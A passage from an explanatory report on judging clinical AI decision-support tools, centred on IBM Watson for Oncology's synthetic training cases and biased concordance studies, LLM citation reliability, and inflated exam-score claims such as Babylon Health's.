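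Watson didn't depart from standard guidelines everywhere, though. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, used 190 synthetic cases to compare Watson's advice with the 2017 American guideline on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery. Agreement varied from case to case, but Watson never suggested chemotherapy when the guideline didn't recommend it. The study covered only one decision in one cancer, and a fairly well-studied one. For other decisions, Norden's proposal to build on standard guidelines would have had Memorial Sloan Kettering identify its own approaches within them, which is sensible because a doctor could then see each departure and decide whether to follow it.

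### The training cases

Norden's presentation of July 27, 2017 gave the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. The cases were synthetic, and one or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer. Norden described the number of cases as "determined without statistical input" and said the "inadequacy of the training cases" had undermined the product.

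Three oncologists attended the bladder session, so "one or two" may not hold for every cancer. The small number of doctors still matters as much as the number of cases. If one doctor decides every case, nobody can tell which decisions a colleague would have made differently. Having two doctors answer the same cases separately would at least show where they disagree, and the system's advice deserves the least confidence there.

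IBM and its partners gave the public a different impression of the training. eWeek's *IBM Watson to Aid Sloan-Kettering With Cancer Research* reported that the original plan included an anonymized database of the hospital's patients. Three years into the partnership, the trade publication MM&M wrote that the team had loaded "thousands of patient cases". The Hospitalist, covering a cancer conference in December 2016, reported more than 1,000 training cases and did not mention that any were invented. In product information dated February 15, 2017, IBM said that Watson compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". About two months before STAT published the slides in July 2018, IBM senior vice president John Kelly said that Watson had taken in "all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results".

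The word "thousands" may have been accurate, since eight cancers with between 106 and 635 cases each come to between 1,377 and 4,551 cases. The word "historical" is the problem, although it may once have been true. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that the team used historical cases at first, in 2014, before IBM decided that synthetic ones were better suited. The bladder cancer trainers also planned to use real patients in later sessions. So real patients' cases were probably used in some of the training, but nothing in the record supports Kelly's "all", or his "results", since the system didn't learn from what happened to patients. Kelly himself said it was critical for everyone involved to know what data had trained the system. A table giving the number of real and synthetic cases for each cancer, with dates, would have provided this information.

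### The hospital's defense

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the synthetic cases by saying that cancer treatment changes quickly, so old records show care that doctors would no longer give. It added that invented cases let the system cover a wider range of treatments than individual patients had received, and that the doctors had designed them to represent groups of the hospital's real patients.

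The first point is a good reason not to copy old treatments, but a weaker reason not to use the records of past patients. The doctors could have taken a real patient from 2012, with her actual combination of tumor, age and other illnesses, and written down how they would treat her in 2017. This would work for many patients, though some older records may lack the result of a genetic test that now determines the treatment.

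Convenience may also have played a part, since writing a clean case from scratch is much easier than extracting one from a hospital record. In Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, Ari Caroline, who worked on the project at Memorial Sloan Kettering until about 2014, described the same trouble with doctors' notes that Chin's team had in Houston. Breast cancer treatment, for example, depends on whether the tumor is positive for a marker called HER2, but the coded diagnosis didn't include that. In late 2017 the hospital hired another company, Cota, to help analyze its historical records, and its spokeswoman said that insights in such records were often inaccessible.

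The hospital could have tested the claim that the synthetic cases were representative, and Jonathan Chen of Stanford told STAT that he would want to see such a test. It could have drawn a few hundred patients at random from the previous year and compared them with the synthetic ones, counting, for example, how many were over 75, had kidney disease as well as cancer, or had an incomplete record. Doctors who had not written the training cases could then have chosen treatments for the real patients and for a fresh set of synthetic ones. If Watson's advice had matched their choices equally often on both sets, the defense would have been largely right. If it had matched less often on the real patients, that would have suggested that the synthetic cases were too tidy.

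### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a cancer's treatment depends on ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes and whether the kidneys work normally. Each attribute doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten give 1,024. Even if no two of the 106 ovarian cases were alike, they would cover about a tenth of those combinations.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Combinations | Largest share that 106 cases could match |
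|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100% |
| 7 | 128 | 83% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1.3% |

This shows that a system trained on 106 cases must usually advise on patients unlike any it was trained on, but not that its advice will be bad. Some combinations are impossible or so rare that no doctor will meet them. If the treatment is the same whether or not the patient has diabetes, one case can stand for both. A system can also generalize, as a doctor does. If only four of the ten attributes change the treatment, 106 well-chosen cases could cover each of the 16 combinations six times. If the cases are badly chosen, the common combinations might get 30 each and a rare but important one might get none.

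A buyer therefore needs to know how many cases there are for each combination that changes the treatment, rather than the total, which is why Norden wanted a statistician involved. In the work by Keikes and colleagues, Watson needed at least 13 items of information to advise on chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, and several of them had more than two possible values. The Dutch team wrote 190 synthetic cases to test that one decision reasonably thoroughly, and still considered their range of ages and other illnesses too narrow. Testing every branch of a guideline isn't the same as training a system, but 106 cases seem few by comparison for everything about ovarian cancer.

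Keikes and colleagues also show that synthetic cases have a proper use. A series of real patients contains mostly common situations, but doctors are more likely to want advice on unusual ones. Synthetic cases can fill that gap in a test, as long as the test also includes real patients.

What a system does when a patient falls outside its training also matters. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Watson gave no recommendation for 33 of 182 patients with lung cancer (18 percent). The manual listed such exclusions in advance. Giving no recommendation makes the product less useful, but it is much better than guessing. It was apparently also an improvement, since Caroline recalled that the early version made recommendations even when it lacked the information to do so.

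A gap is harder to notice when the system leaves out an attribute entirely. One of Liu's patients had both lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiation, but the doctors feared this could make the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient, so they treated the infection first. More training cases would have helped only if some of them included tuberculosis.

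### Keeping the advice current

Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead Watson trainer, told Scientific American that updating the system had "been a struggle". He said one conference presentation had, within a week, changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer. Watson couldn't be updated that quickly. "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases," he said.

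The 10,000 articles a month didn't solve this, because a new article changed what the search could find but not what the system recommended. Letting the articles change the advice directly wouldn't have been simple either. Kris pointed out, in a remark that Dark Daily repeats, that what doctors take from a paper may not be its main point. For example, a side result in a trial of one drug might give doctors the reason to stop using another.

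Liu and colleagues wrote that IBM updated the system every one or two months. They also noted that the American lung cancer guideline changed nine times in 2017, about once every six weeks, so this schedule was roughly fast enough in principle. But Norden's slides described the product as slow to adapt, and an update that adds articles or a new type of cancer may leave an old recommendation unchanged. Doctors fall behind too. In one rectal cancer case that Suwanvecho and colleagues describe, a panel of oncologists at a Thai hospital judged both Watson's recommendation and the treatment the hospital had given to be out of date.

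A buyer can check this without seeing inside the system. Keikes and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed set of test patients and running them regularly, so that doctors learn when the advice for some group has changed. The hospital can also add a few patients for whom the correct treatment has recently changed. If the advice for them stays the same after the seller's next update, the update has missed that change.

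### What to ask about a language model

A modern answer system can get its medical knowledge from training and from retrieval. Training usually includes answers that people have written or rated, as well as general text. Those people have some of the influence that the New York doctors had over Watson. In a common design for retrieval, software splits trusted documents into passages, finds those most similar in meaning to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer based on them.

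Retrieval makes a product easier to keep current, since its owner can replace a document without retraining the model. But *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that answers produced this way can still contain false statements. The model may draw a sentence from its training or misread the passage, and the citation will look the same as one under a correct answer. Kang's problem can therefore recur in a system with a completely different design.

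| Question | What to ask the seller for | What the buyer can test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn from? | The date when its training text ends; who wrote or rated the medical answers, and which guidelines they followed | Questions on which those guidelines differ from the hospital's |
| Which sources does it retrieve? | A list of publishers and guideline bodies | The links from 100 typical questions, sorted by type |
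| How old are they? | The date of the last update, and how the seller removes withdrawn papers | Treatments that changed in the past year |
| Do they support the answer? | A claim-by-claim check of the current version | The cited passages, read by clinicians |

The sources can be poor even when the product searches the live web. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports on 540 answers that Microsoft's Copilot gave about dietary supplements. Of the 3,081 links in those answers, about 61 percent led to blogs and other unregulated medical sites, and 73 percent led to sources that the researchers classed as unverified. Their "verified" group included Wikipedia and supplement manufacturers, so a hospital wouldn't want some of the remaining 27 percent either. Web information about supplements is also unusually bad. A product for clinicians that searches only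 guidelines and journals should do far better, and the buyer can check this by sorting its links by type of source.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things to check about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Early language models often failed the first check. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers looked up 162 references that a chat tool based on GPT-4 had given without being asked for any, and could confirm that only 60 (37 percent) existed. Later, *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found that in one setup GPT-5.0 gave fully correct details for about 62 percent of the journal articles it cited but only 36 percent of the books. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.0 several times, so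 these results don't describe a product on sale in late 2026. Anyone can repeat the count on a current model in a day or two.

A real source may still not support the statement it is cited for. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether the sources that models cited supported the medical statements in their answers. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that a valid link didn't guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieved documents first.

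Sellers can report the share of individual claims that sources support, or the share of answers in which every claim is supported. Suppose a typical answer makes ten claims, and the sources support each claim 95 percent of the time. If the errors fall at random, only about 60 percent of answers will have support for all ten claims (0.95 to the tenth power). A seller could truthfully advertise 95 percent even though about two in five answers contain an unsupported claim. A buyer should ask for both figures, and for a separate count of unsupported claims that could change a treatment. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that models often give no references unless the user requests them, so the test should also use the settings that clinicians will have.

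The study that Watson showed Kang would have passed the first check, and also the second if the claim were simply that taxanes work against breast cancer. It failed the third because it didn't match the patient. Software that compares a sentence with its source can easily miss this mismatch, but a clinician can expose it by entering the same woman twice, once with cancer in the lymph nodes and once without. If the treatment should differ and doesn't, the system has ignored her lymph node status. If the treatment rightly differs but both answers cite the same study, someone needs to read that study to see which of the two women it was about.

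## Judging studies that measure agreement with doctors

Concordance is the percentage of cases in which the system and the doctors choose the same treatment. If Watson and a tumor board agree on 60 of 80 patients, concordance is 75 percent. Researchers first have to decide what counts as a match, which patients to include, and whose choice to use as the reference standard. These decisions can change the result by more than 30 percentage points even if the system stays the same.

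### Three results from the same patients

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled the results of nine studies. Seven of them reported which of Watson's categories the tumor board's choice of treatment fell into, for 1,738 patients in all. The choice was green (recommended) for 959 patients, orange ("for consideration") for 503 and red (not recommended) for 166. Zhou and colleagues classed the remaining 110 choices as "not available", meaning that Watson didn't support them.

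| What counts as a match | Patients in the total | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| Green only | All 1,738 | 55% |
| Green or orange | All 1,738 | 84% |
| Green or orange | The 1,628 left without the "not available" cases | 90% |

A fair argument for counting orange is that many patients have more than one acceptable treatment, and orange was supposed to mean an alternative supported by evidence. However, Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, a critique of one such study, pointed out that a longer list is easier to match. If six treatments are plausible and the system lists four of them at random, it will include the doctors' choice two times out of three. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the doctors' choice appeared.

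Excluding patients whom the system can't handle also raises the measured agreement. Liu and colleagues reported 65.8 percent concordance for 149 Chinese lung cancer patients, after excluding 33 for whom Watson gave no recommendation. Including them would have lowered concordance to 54 percent. Excluding them may be reasonable in a study of the quality of Watson's advice, but a hospital has to count them to know how often the product will help.

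Without blinding, doctors may see the system's answer before they commit to their own and adopt it, and a reviewer who knows which answer came from the system may be more or less generous in calling two treatments equivalent. According to Zhou and colleagues, seven of the nine studies either used no blinding or didn't describe it. They thought this would not affect the results, which is hard to accept because, in the American study by McNamara and colleagues, oncologists who didn't specialize in breast cancer changed about 39 percent of their choices after seeing Watson's.

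The reference standard can matter as much as the definition of a match. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) compared Watson with both a tumor board and the American guideline for the same 69 patients. Watson's green options matched the board's choice for 46 percent of patients but complied with the guideline for 88 percent. The board's choices complied for 97 percent, so Watson and the board often chose different treatments that the guideline allows. Counting orange options as matches too raised agreement with the board to 87 percent.

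A high agreement rate may only reflect how common one treatment is. If 80 percent of patients with some cancer get the same drug combination, a program that recommends it to everyone agrees with their doctors 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement. Zero means no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement.

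Kim and colleagues used kappa to test whether Watson and the board complied with the guideline for the same patients. The board complied for 67 of the 69 patients, and Watson for 64 when orange options were included. The published totals imply that both complied or both failed to comply for 64 patients, or 92.8 percent. Because nearly every choice complied, chance alone would produce 90.3 percent agreement, so kappa was only 0.255.

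### The 93 percent result from Manipal

The best-known agreement study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), reported 93 percent concordance between Watson and the tumor board at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India, for 638 breast cancers. Several of its authors, including Andrew Norden, worked for IBM.

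The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and the researchers ran the same cases through Watson in 2016. According to Coiera's critique, Watson at first marked the board's choice green in 46 percent of cases, and green or orange in 73 percent. Because treatments and guidelines had changed since 2014, the board then reviewed cases a second time, blinded, but only those without agreement. Concordance rose to 93 percent, and the number of disagreements fell from about 172 to about 45.

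It was reasonable to allow for new treatments, but reconsidering only the disagreements was a mistake, because concordance could then rise but not fall. Suppose two treatments are equally good, the board chooses between them by tossing a coin, and the system always recommends the first. The board and the system agree on half of the patients. If the board tosses again only for the other half, concordance rises to 75 percent, although neither the board nor the system has become any better at choosing treatments. If the board tosses again for everyone, concordance stays at about 50 percent.

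A tumor board's decisions are far more consistent than coin flips, so some of the rise at Manipal probably did reflect new treatments. The study can't show how much, because the board never reconsidered the roughly 466 cases on which it had agreed with Watson. If it had reconsidered them and moved away from Watson's options in one in ten, the final agreement rate would have been about 86 percent. If the board's members knew how the researchers had picked the cases for review, they also knew that Watson had disagreed with their earlier decision in every one.

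Coiera raised other problems. The study left out four rarer types of breast cancer because IBM had not trained Watson on them, and the abstract didn't mention this. Two senior oncology trainees read the records and entered the details, but no one tested whether they would have entered the same patient in the same way. The 93 percent agreement rate therefore describes Watson together with two trained doctors who had already read the records.

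S. P. Somashekhar, who chaired the Manipal center, presented an earlier version of the result at a conference in December 2016, with a final figure of 90 percent. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, a blog post from the time, cited the rise from 73 to 90 percent as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. It also reported 45 percent agreement for metastatic cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. The Hospitalist reported 79 percent for the 514 non-metastatic cases and 46 percent for the 124 metastatic ones. Across all 638 cases, those figures average 73 percent, so they must come from the first comparison. Fierce Biotech's *Study* presented similar figures as a breakdown of the 90 percent, but both are too low to average 90.

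IBM's post said of the metastatic cases that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden good recommendations because of a patient's circumstances. That may be true of many of these cases. But Norden told Fierce Biotech both that the study was not designed to prove either side right or wrong and that the 90 percent agreement validated the system as useful. If agreement counts in the system's favor and disagreement doesn't count against it, the study cannot produce a bad result.

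### Pooling the studies

Zhou and colleagues gave an overall concordance of 81.5 percent when treatments Watson marked orange counted as matches and 52.7 percent when they didn't. The figures come from slightly different sets of studies, with 1,807 and 2,463 patients. The first figure also has an error somewhere, because the matches they list by cancer stage add up to 84 percent.

A larger problem is that Somashekhar's team in India supplied 1,000 of the 1,807 patients. The breast cancer totals are possible only if the pooled analysis used the Manipal study's 93 percent agreement figure rather than the 73 percent from its first comparison. Using 73 percent would lower the pooled result by about seven points. Pooling makes a result more precise, but it doesn't remove bias in the original studies.

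In *A systematic review of concordance studies using Watson for Oncology* (2020), Draulis, Rhee and colleagues found that across nine breast cancer studies, Watson had 90.7 percent agreement with tumor boards and 59.9 percent with individual clinicians. The team, which included IBM staff, suggested that boards agreed with Watson more because of their combined expertise, and that the gap illustrated a role for decision support. But 1,258 of the 1,528 patients in the tumor board group came from Manipal, a hospital in India, and 1,997 of the 2,899 in the other group came from one Chinese study, so the comparison is mostly between one hospital and one group of Chinese doctors. Without Manipal, agreement with boards averages just over 82 percent.

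The most recent review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (July 2026), covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology. The reviewers considered the studies too different to pool, so they reported a range of agreement from 23.2 to 95.8 percent. The lowest figure comes from 95 South Korean breast cancer patients and the highest from 24 Chinese ovarian cancer patients, with agreement in 23 cases. The review also lists 11.9 percent for 42 patients with stomach cancer, so the true range is wider.

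A buyer can't judge how good Watson was from such a wide range. The studies differed in the cancers they covered, the software version, the definition of a match and the drugs available to local patients. The review also covers 15 studies of language models, most of which used the same basic measure on even fewer patients. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 16 percent on ten breast cancer cases, while two later models scored 93 percent on 171 prostate cancer cases. Newer models have replaced all of these, but anyone who tests the current ones by counting matches will still have to choose which cases to include and what counts as a match.

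### Why agreement shows neither correctness nor benefit

Suppose doctors choose the best treatment for 80 percent of their patients, and a system agrees with them on 90 percent. If the doctors are right in every disagreement, the system chooses the best treatment for only 70 percent of patients. If the system is right in every disagreement, it chooses the best treatment for 90 percent. A 90 percent agreement rate can therefore describe a system that is clearly worse than the doctors or one that is clearly better, and researchers have to examine the disagreements to tell which.

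Cases where the system and the doctor agree also need examining, because both can make the same mistake. This is likely when both learned from the same guideline and it has since gone out of date.

Agreement changes nothing for the patient when the doctors had already chosen the same treatment, as at Jupiter Medical Center. Vincent The, who worked for a Dutch company that was helping IBM introduce Watson in the Netherlands, told STAT that his company wasn't interested in concordance but in "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking". A system can improve a specialist's decisions only when it disagrees with the specialist, and only if it is right in enough of those disagreements to justify the time spent on the other cases.

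Some researchers have looked for a link between agreement and survival. In one of the stomach cancer studies in the 2026 review, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Two colorectal cancer studies also found better survival with matching treatment. If Watson's advice caused these differences, they would matter far more than any concordance figure.

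But no one assigned patients to follow Watson's advice or ignore it. If a patient is too frail for the standard treatment, doctors may choose a gentler one that Watson didn't recommend, and the patient may die sooner because of the frailty. The review raised a similar concern about one of the colorectal studies, in which patients with advanced disease had both lower concordance and worse survival. The original researchers adjusted their results statistically, but such adjustments can correct only for recorded factors.

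### The blinded study in Bangkok

Suwanvecho and colleagues designed a better test at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. They asked a panel of oncologists to judge both the doctors' choices and Watson's, instead of assuming the doctors were right. The patients had breast, colon, lung or rectal cancer, and their doctors had chosen treatments in 2017 and 2018 without seeing Watson's advice. Staff paired each treatment with one of Watson's green options, which gave 313 pairs from fewer than 280 patients.

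The researchers set aside the pairs in which both treatments were the same. For the other 147 pairs, they hid which treatment came from Watson and randomized the order. Four oncologists then agreed on whether each treatment was acceptable.

| Result | Pairs | Share of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, not reviewed | 166 | 53% |
| Different but equally acceptable | 21 | 7% |
| Both acceptable, panel preferred Watson's | 18 | 6% |
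| Both acceptable, panel preferred the clinicians' | 14 | 4% |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 | 15% |
| Only the clinicians' unacceptable | 19 | 6% |
| Both unacceptable | 28 | 9% |

A headline could use any of several figures from this table. The two sides chose identical treatments in 53 percent of pairs, and identical or equally acceptable ones in 187 pairs (60 percent). Both treatments were acceptable in 219 pairs (70 percent). The 2026 review lists this last measure as the study's concordance. For breast cancer, that measure is 59.5 percent, although the two treatments were identical in only 35 percent of pairs.

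The numbers of unacceptable treatments are more useful to a buyer. The panel rejected Watson's option in 75 pairs (24 percent) and the clinicians' in 47 (15 percent). Most agreement studies don't report the clinicians' rejection rate. Without it, a reader might think that 24 percent was normal for difficult cases, or that the clinicians made no choices their colleagues would reject.

The gap between Watson and the clinicians also varied by cancer. There was hardly any gap for breast cancer, where 36 of Watson's 126 options were unacceptable, compared with 33 of the clinicians' 126. For lung cancer the counts were 24 and 9 out of 88, and for colon cancer they were 11 and 3 out of 70. The overall figure would therefore have understated the problem for a hospital that treated mostly lung cancer.

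Some limits of the panel's verdicts favor Watson. The researchers included only cases in which Watson's options were available in Thailand, so the study can't show how often it recommended a treatment patients couldn't get. They also left out pairs where Watson offered several green options and none matched the clinicians' treatment, to keep the panel from guessing which side was Watson's. This precaution was sensible, but it removed some of the disagreements.

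Other limits favor the clinicians. The panel came from the clinicians' own hospital and defined "acceptable" as following that hospital's practices. Its members may also have recognized their colleagues' habits despite the masking. An outside panel might have accepted more of Watson's options.

The panel met in 2019, when some treatments from 2017 and 2018 were out of date. This may explain some of the 28 pairs in which it rejected both treatments. The 166 identical pairs may also include outdated treatments. If so, reviewing them would have raised both rates of unacceptable treatment without changing the gap between them.

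IBM paid for the study, but the design allowed a result that was bad for Watson, and the authors published it. The discussion section reports that the panel rejected Watson's options more often than the clinicians', although the abstract emphasizes the 70 percent figure and the 18 to 14 preference for Watson where both options were acceptable.

### When agreement is worth measuring

Measuring agreement is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk. If a system often disagrees with competent doctors, the hospital should find out why before anyone relies on it. One Danish hospital found about 33 percent agreement and didn't buy Watson, so the measure can lead to a useful decision. Suwanvecho and colleagues called blinded evaluation a "first step", to be followed by comparisons of clinicians with and without the system and then studies of patients' long-term health. Coiera also accepted agreement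 as a technical checkpoint on the way to a clinical trial.

The case for measuring agreement with doctors is strongest where specialists are scarce. A system that only reproduces the decisions of a good tumor board adds little for that board, but it could be valuable in a town with no oncologist. Somashekhar and colleagues drew this conclusion from the Manipal study. If the system matches expert decisions for 90 percent of patients and the local doctor alone would do so for 70 percent, the system could help even if it never improves on the experts.

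Still, the Manipal study reported only the first of those two numbers, and it did so for the experts' own patients, with trained doctors entering the data. Supporting the argument also requires the local doctor's score without the system, and evidence that this doctor would follow the system's good advice and reject its bad advice.

Agreement can also be the right measure when the purpose is to save experts' time. In *Augmentation of a minimal multidisciplinary tumor board with clinical decision support*, Ruta, Preininger and colleagues (2021) studied whether a smaller board with Watson could sort breast cancer patients in the United Kingdom, where every cancer patient must go before a full board. If a hospital wants the smaller board to reach the same decisions as the full one, it makes sense to count how often it does. The full board's decisions may still be wrong, but patients would be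 no worse off if the smaller board made the same ones.

### Did Watson change decisions?

McNamara and colleagues tested how doctors' choices change when they see Watson's advice. Ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for breast cancer patients, then chose again after seeing Watson's options and data on how similar patients had been treated elsewhere. The share of their choices that were among Watson's green or orange options rose from 75.5 to 95.3 percent. For the breast cancer specialists, it fell slightly, from 89.7 to 88.5 percent.

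The paper described this as an improvement in the non-specialists' decisions, but it used Watson as the reference standard, so doctors scored better by agreeing with Watson whether or not it was right. The non-specialists ended up closer to Watson than the specialists were. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three specialists had rejected Watson's advice. A non-specialist who switched to that advice would have been counted as improving, despite now disagreeing with most of the specialists.

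Many of the changes may still have been improvements, since the specialists usually agreed with Watson. The researchers could have checked this by comparing each non-specialist's first and second choices with the specialists' choice for the same patient.

A much larger study of changed decisions came from Manipal. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, reported by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues at a 2019 conference, covered patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer. The tumor board made its decision, then saw Watson's recommendation and the supporting evidence, and changed its decision in 136 cases (13.6 percent). The board cited recent evidence for a newer treatment in 55 percent of those cases, a better personalized alternative in 30 percent, and new insights from patients' data and clinical experience in the rest.

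This is better evidence of usefulness than any concordance figure, because experienced specialists changed real decisions and gave reasons. But the researchers called the 13.6 percent an "incremental advantage", which assumes that every change was an improvement. They reported no patient outcomes, and no independent panel compared the old decisions with the new ones. They also had no comparison group in which the board reconsidered its decisions without Watson. In the first Manipal study, the board revised many of its older decisions in a blinded review, which suggests that the missing comparison matters.

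The reported concordance is also puzzling. It was 92 percent overall, though the figures for the four cancers average about 90. At 92 percent, Watson and the board disagreed in only 80 cases, fewer than the 136 in which the board changed its decision. The board may have often switched between two treatments that both counted as matches. Or the researchers may have measured agreement after the changes, in which case it could have been as low as 78 percent beforehand.

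Suwanvecho and colleagues cite another study, of high-risk breast cancer, in which a board using Watson changed 5 percent of its decisions and compliance with guidelines rose from 89 to 97 percent. Those figures can't both describe the same patients, because changing 5 percent of decisions can raise compliance by at most five points. Guidelines are at least a standard outside the system, although Watson had an advantage on this measure because it used American guidelines itself.

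### A study that the system could fail

In an internal presentation in 2017, Norden, a co-author of the Manipal paper, described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", STAT reported. The researchers counted orange options, left out cancers that the system doesn't cover, and gave doctors a second look at old decisions. As they applied them, each of these choices could only raise the result. There are respectable reasons for all three, and Norden's remark doesn't prove that anyone set out to mislead.

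A hospital can avoid this by fixing the rules before anyone runs the system. It should include every patient with the relevant cancers over a set period, and count patients in the total even if the system gives no answer for them. The doctors should record their choices before they see the system's. The main result should count only matches with the system's first choice, with a separate figure for matches with the longer list and a note of that list's usual length. If the doctors review any cases a second time, they should review all of them. For some of the patients, two people should enter the details separately, to show how much the system's answer depends on who enters them.

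A study that measures a system's agreement with doctors should also measure how often doctors agree with one another. A second group of specialists can decide the same cases without seeing the first group's choices. A system that agrees with each group on 73 percent of patients is doing about as well as a colleague would if the two groups agree with each other on 75 percent, but much worse if they agree on 95 percent.

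Oncologists from another hospital should then judge the treatments, including a sample of the identical ones, without knowing where they came from. If they grade each treatment in detail rather than only checking whether two match, they can separate harmless differences from serious ones. *Exploring Large Language Models* (2024), for example, tested a research system called AMIE on 50 synthetic breast cancer cases, using a detailed scoring guide that covered the safety of the plan and its recommendations on surgery, radiotherapy, chemotherapy and hormone treatment.

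The panel should also record a reason for each disagreement. In one Chinese study in the 2026 review, doctors attributed 48 percent of disagreements to a difference in clinical judgment and 33 percent to Watson's departure from the American guideline. A hospital might accept many of the differences in judgment, but it should ask the seller to explain or correct the departures from the guideline.

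Finally, the hospital should set a pass mark in advance and include enough patients to test it. With 24 patients, a single case moves the result by about four percentage points. The hospital could, for example, require that the panel's rejection rate for the system's treatments be no more than five percentage points higher than its rate for the doctors' own. Watson would have failed that test in Bangkok, where the difference was nine points.

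## Judging exam and benchmark scores

Exam questions come with an answer key, so testing a system on them avoids the dispute over whose treatment plan was right. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a fixed scoring method. MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a model called Darwin became the first to score 100 percent on MedQA. At the same time, its maker, OpenEvidence, announced three models for everyday use, free to U.S. clinicians. A hospital considering one of those three would first need to check whether it is the model that was tested.

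Medical question-answering models have improved greatly since 2017, when IBM's WatsonPaths got 48 percent of its exam questions right. Knowledge of textbook medicine is now seldom the main doubt about a leading model.

### What a written question leaves out

A written exam gives the candidate all the facts of a case to interpret, whereas a patient may reveal some of them only when asked. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), a study of a chatbot made by the British company Babylon Health, includes a test case of a 35-year-old man with hay fever. He first types that he has been sneezing and has a stuffy nose. In reply to an open question, he adds that this happens every spring. He mentions that he has no fever, and that an allergy drug helps but makes him sleepy, only when asked directly.

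Exam writers choose the relevant facts and include enough of them to answer the question, so the score can't show whether a system would have asked for them. A real patient may forget to mention a blood thinner, and the system should then ask about other drugs, but asking earns no marks on a multiple-choice test. The score also doesn't measure whether patients understand the advice and act on it, which requires trials with real users.

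Exam scores are more informative about people than about software. A doctor who passes an exam has usually also spent years talking to patients under supervision, so a good mark comes with abilities the exam didn't test. Software can have the knowledge without those abilities. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, said that AI had become very good at getting 100 percent on multiple-choice tests, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." On a harder test that Microsoft Research released in June 2026, the strongest model got only about 40 percent right, according to Sina's *微软研究院打造的医疗AI"考场"* (2026).

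### Babylon's exam claim

Babylon's chatbot asked people about their symptoms, listed possible causes and advised them where to seek care. In mid-2018 the company announced that its AI had scored 81 percent on questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners (GPs). The exam's average pass mark was 72 percent. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018) reports that Babylon's founder, Ali Parsa, called the results "phenomenal".

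Razzaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon, described the test in a paper. The test had 51 questions on diagnosis. For the 15 modeled on the exam's written part, the system received all the facts at once and got 13 right. The other 36 came from preparation books for the clinical part. For these, the system received only the main complaint and any facts it asked for, and it got 27 right. The 81 percent doesn't appear in the paper, but it is the average of the two success rates, which gives the 15 questions as much weight as the 36. Counting every question equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78 percent. A system with a true success rate of 72 percent would do at least that well about one time in five.

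The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as right if the correct condition was anywhere in the system's top three. In the same paper, on 30 cases from an earlier study, the system put the right condition first in 70.0 percent of cases and the doctors in 75.3 percent. But when any of the top three counted, the system scored 96.7 percent and the doctors 90.3 percent.

The 72 percent was also a poor yardstick. It was the pass mark for the whole exam, which tests much besides diagnosis, and a typical successful candidate scores higher. The doctors' magazine Pulse reported it as the average mark for real doctors. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which runs the exam, replied that Babylon had used revision questions that didn't necessarily represent the range or standard of the real ones. Martin Marshall, its vice chair, called the claim to have beaten the average candidate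 "dubious". As at IBM, the company's researchers were more careful than its publicity. They wrote in their paper that the result did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam.

In the paper's main experiment, independent doctors invented 100 patients, and seven GPs and the chatbot each interviewed people playing them. In an earlier Babylon test, actors played the patients and the chatbot outscored doctors and nurses, but the researchers suspected that actors who strayed from the script had lowered the clinicians' scores, according to IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*. In the 2018 experiment GPs played the patients, which made the scripts more reliable but also meant that the chatbot was questioning people who knew how to describe symptoms. Every patient had a condition that the system covered, and the doctors had to choose their diagnoses from its list.

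| Measure | Babylon | Seven doctors, average | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right condition somewhere on the list | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| List that an independent judge rated at least "okay" | 83.0% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Advice at least as urgent as the judge required | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |

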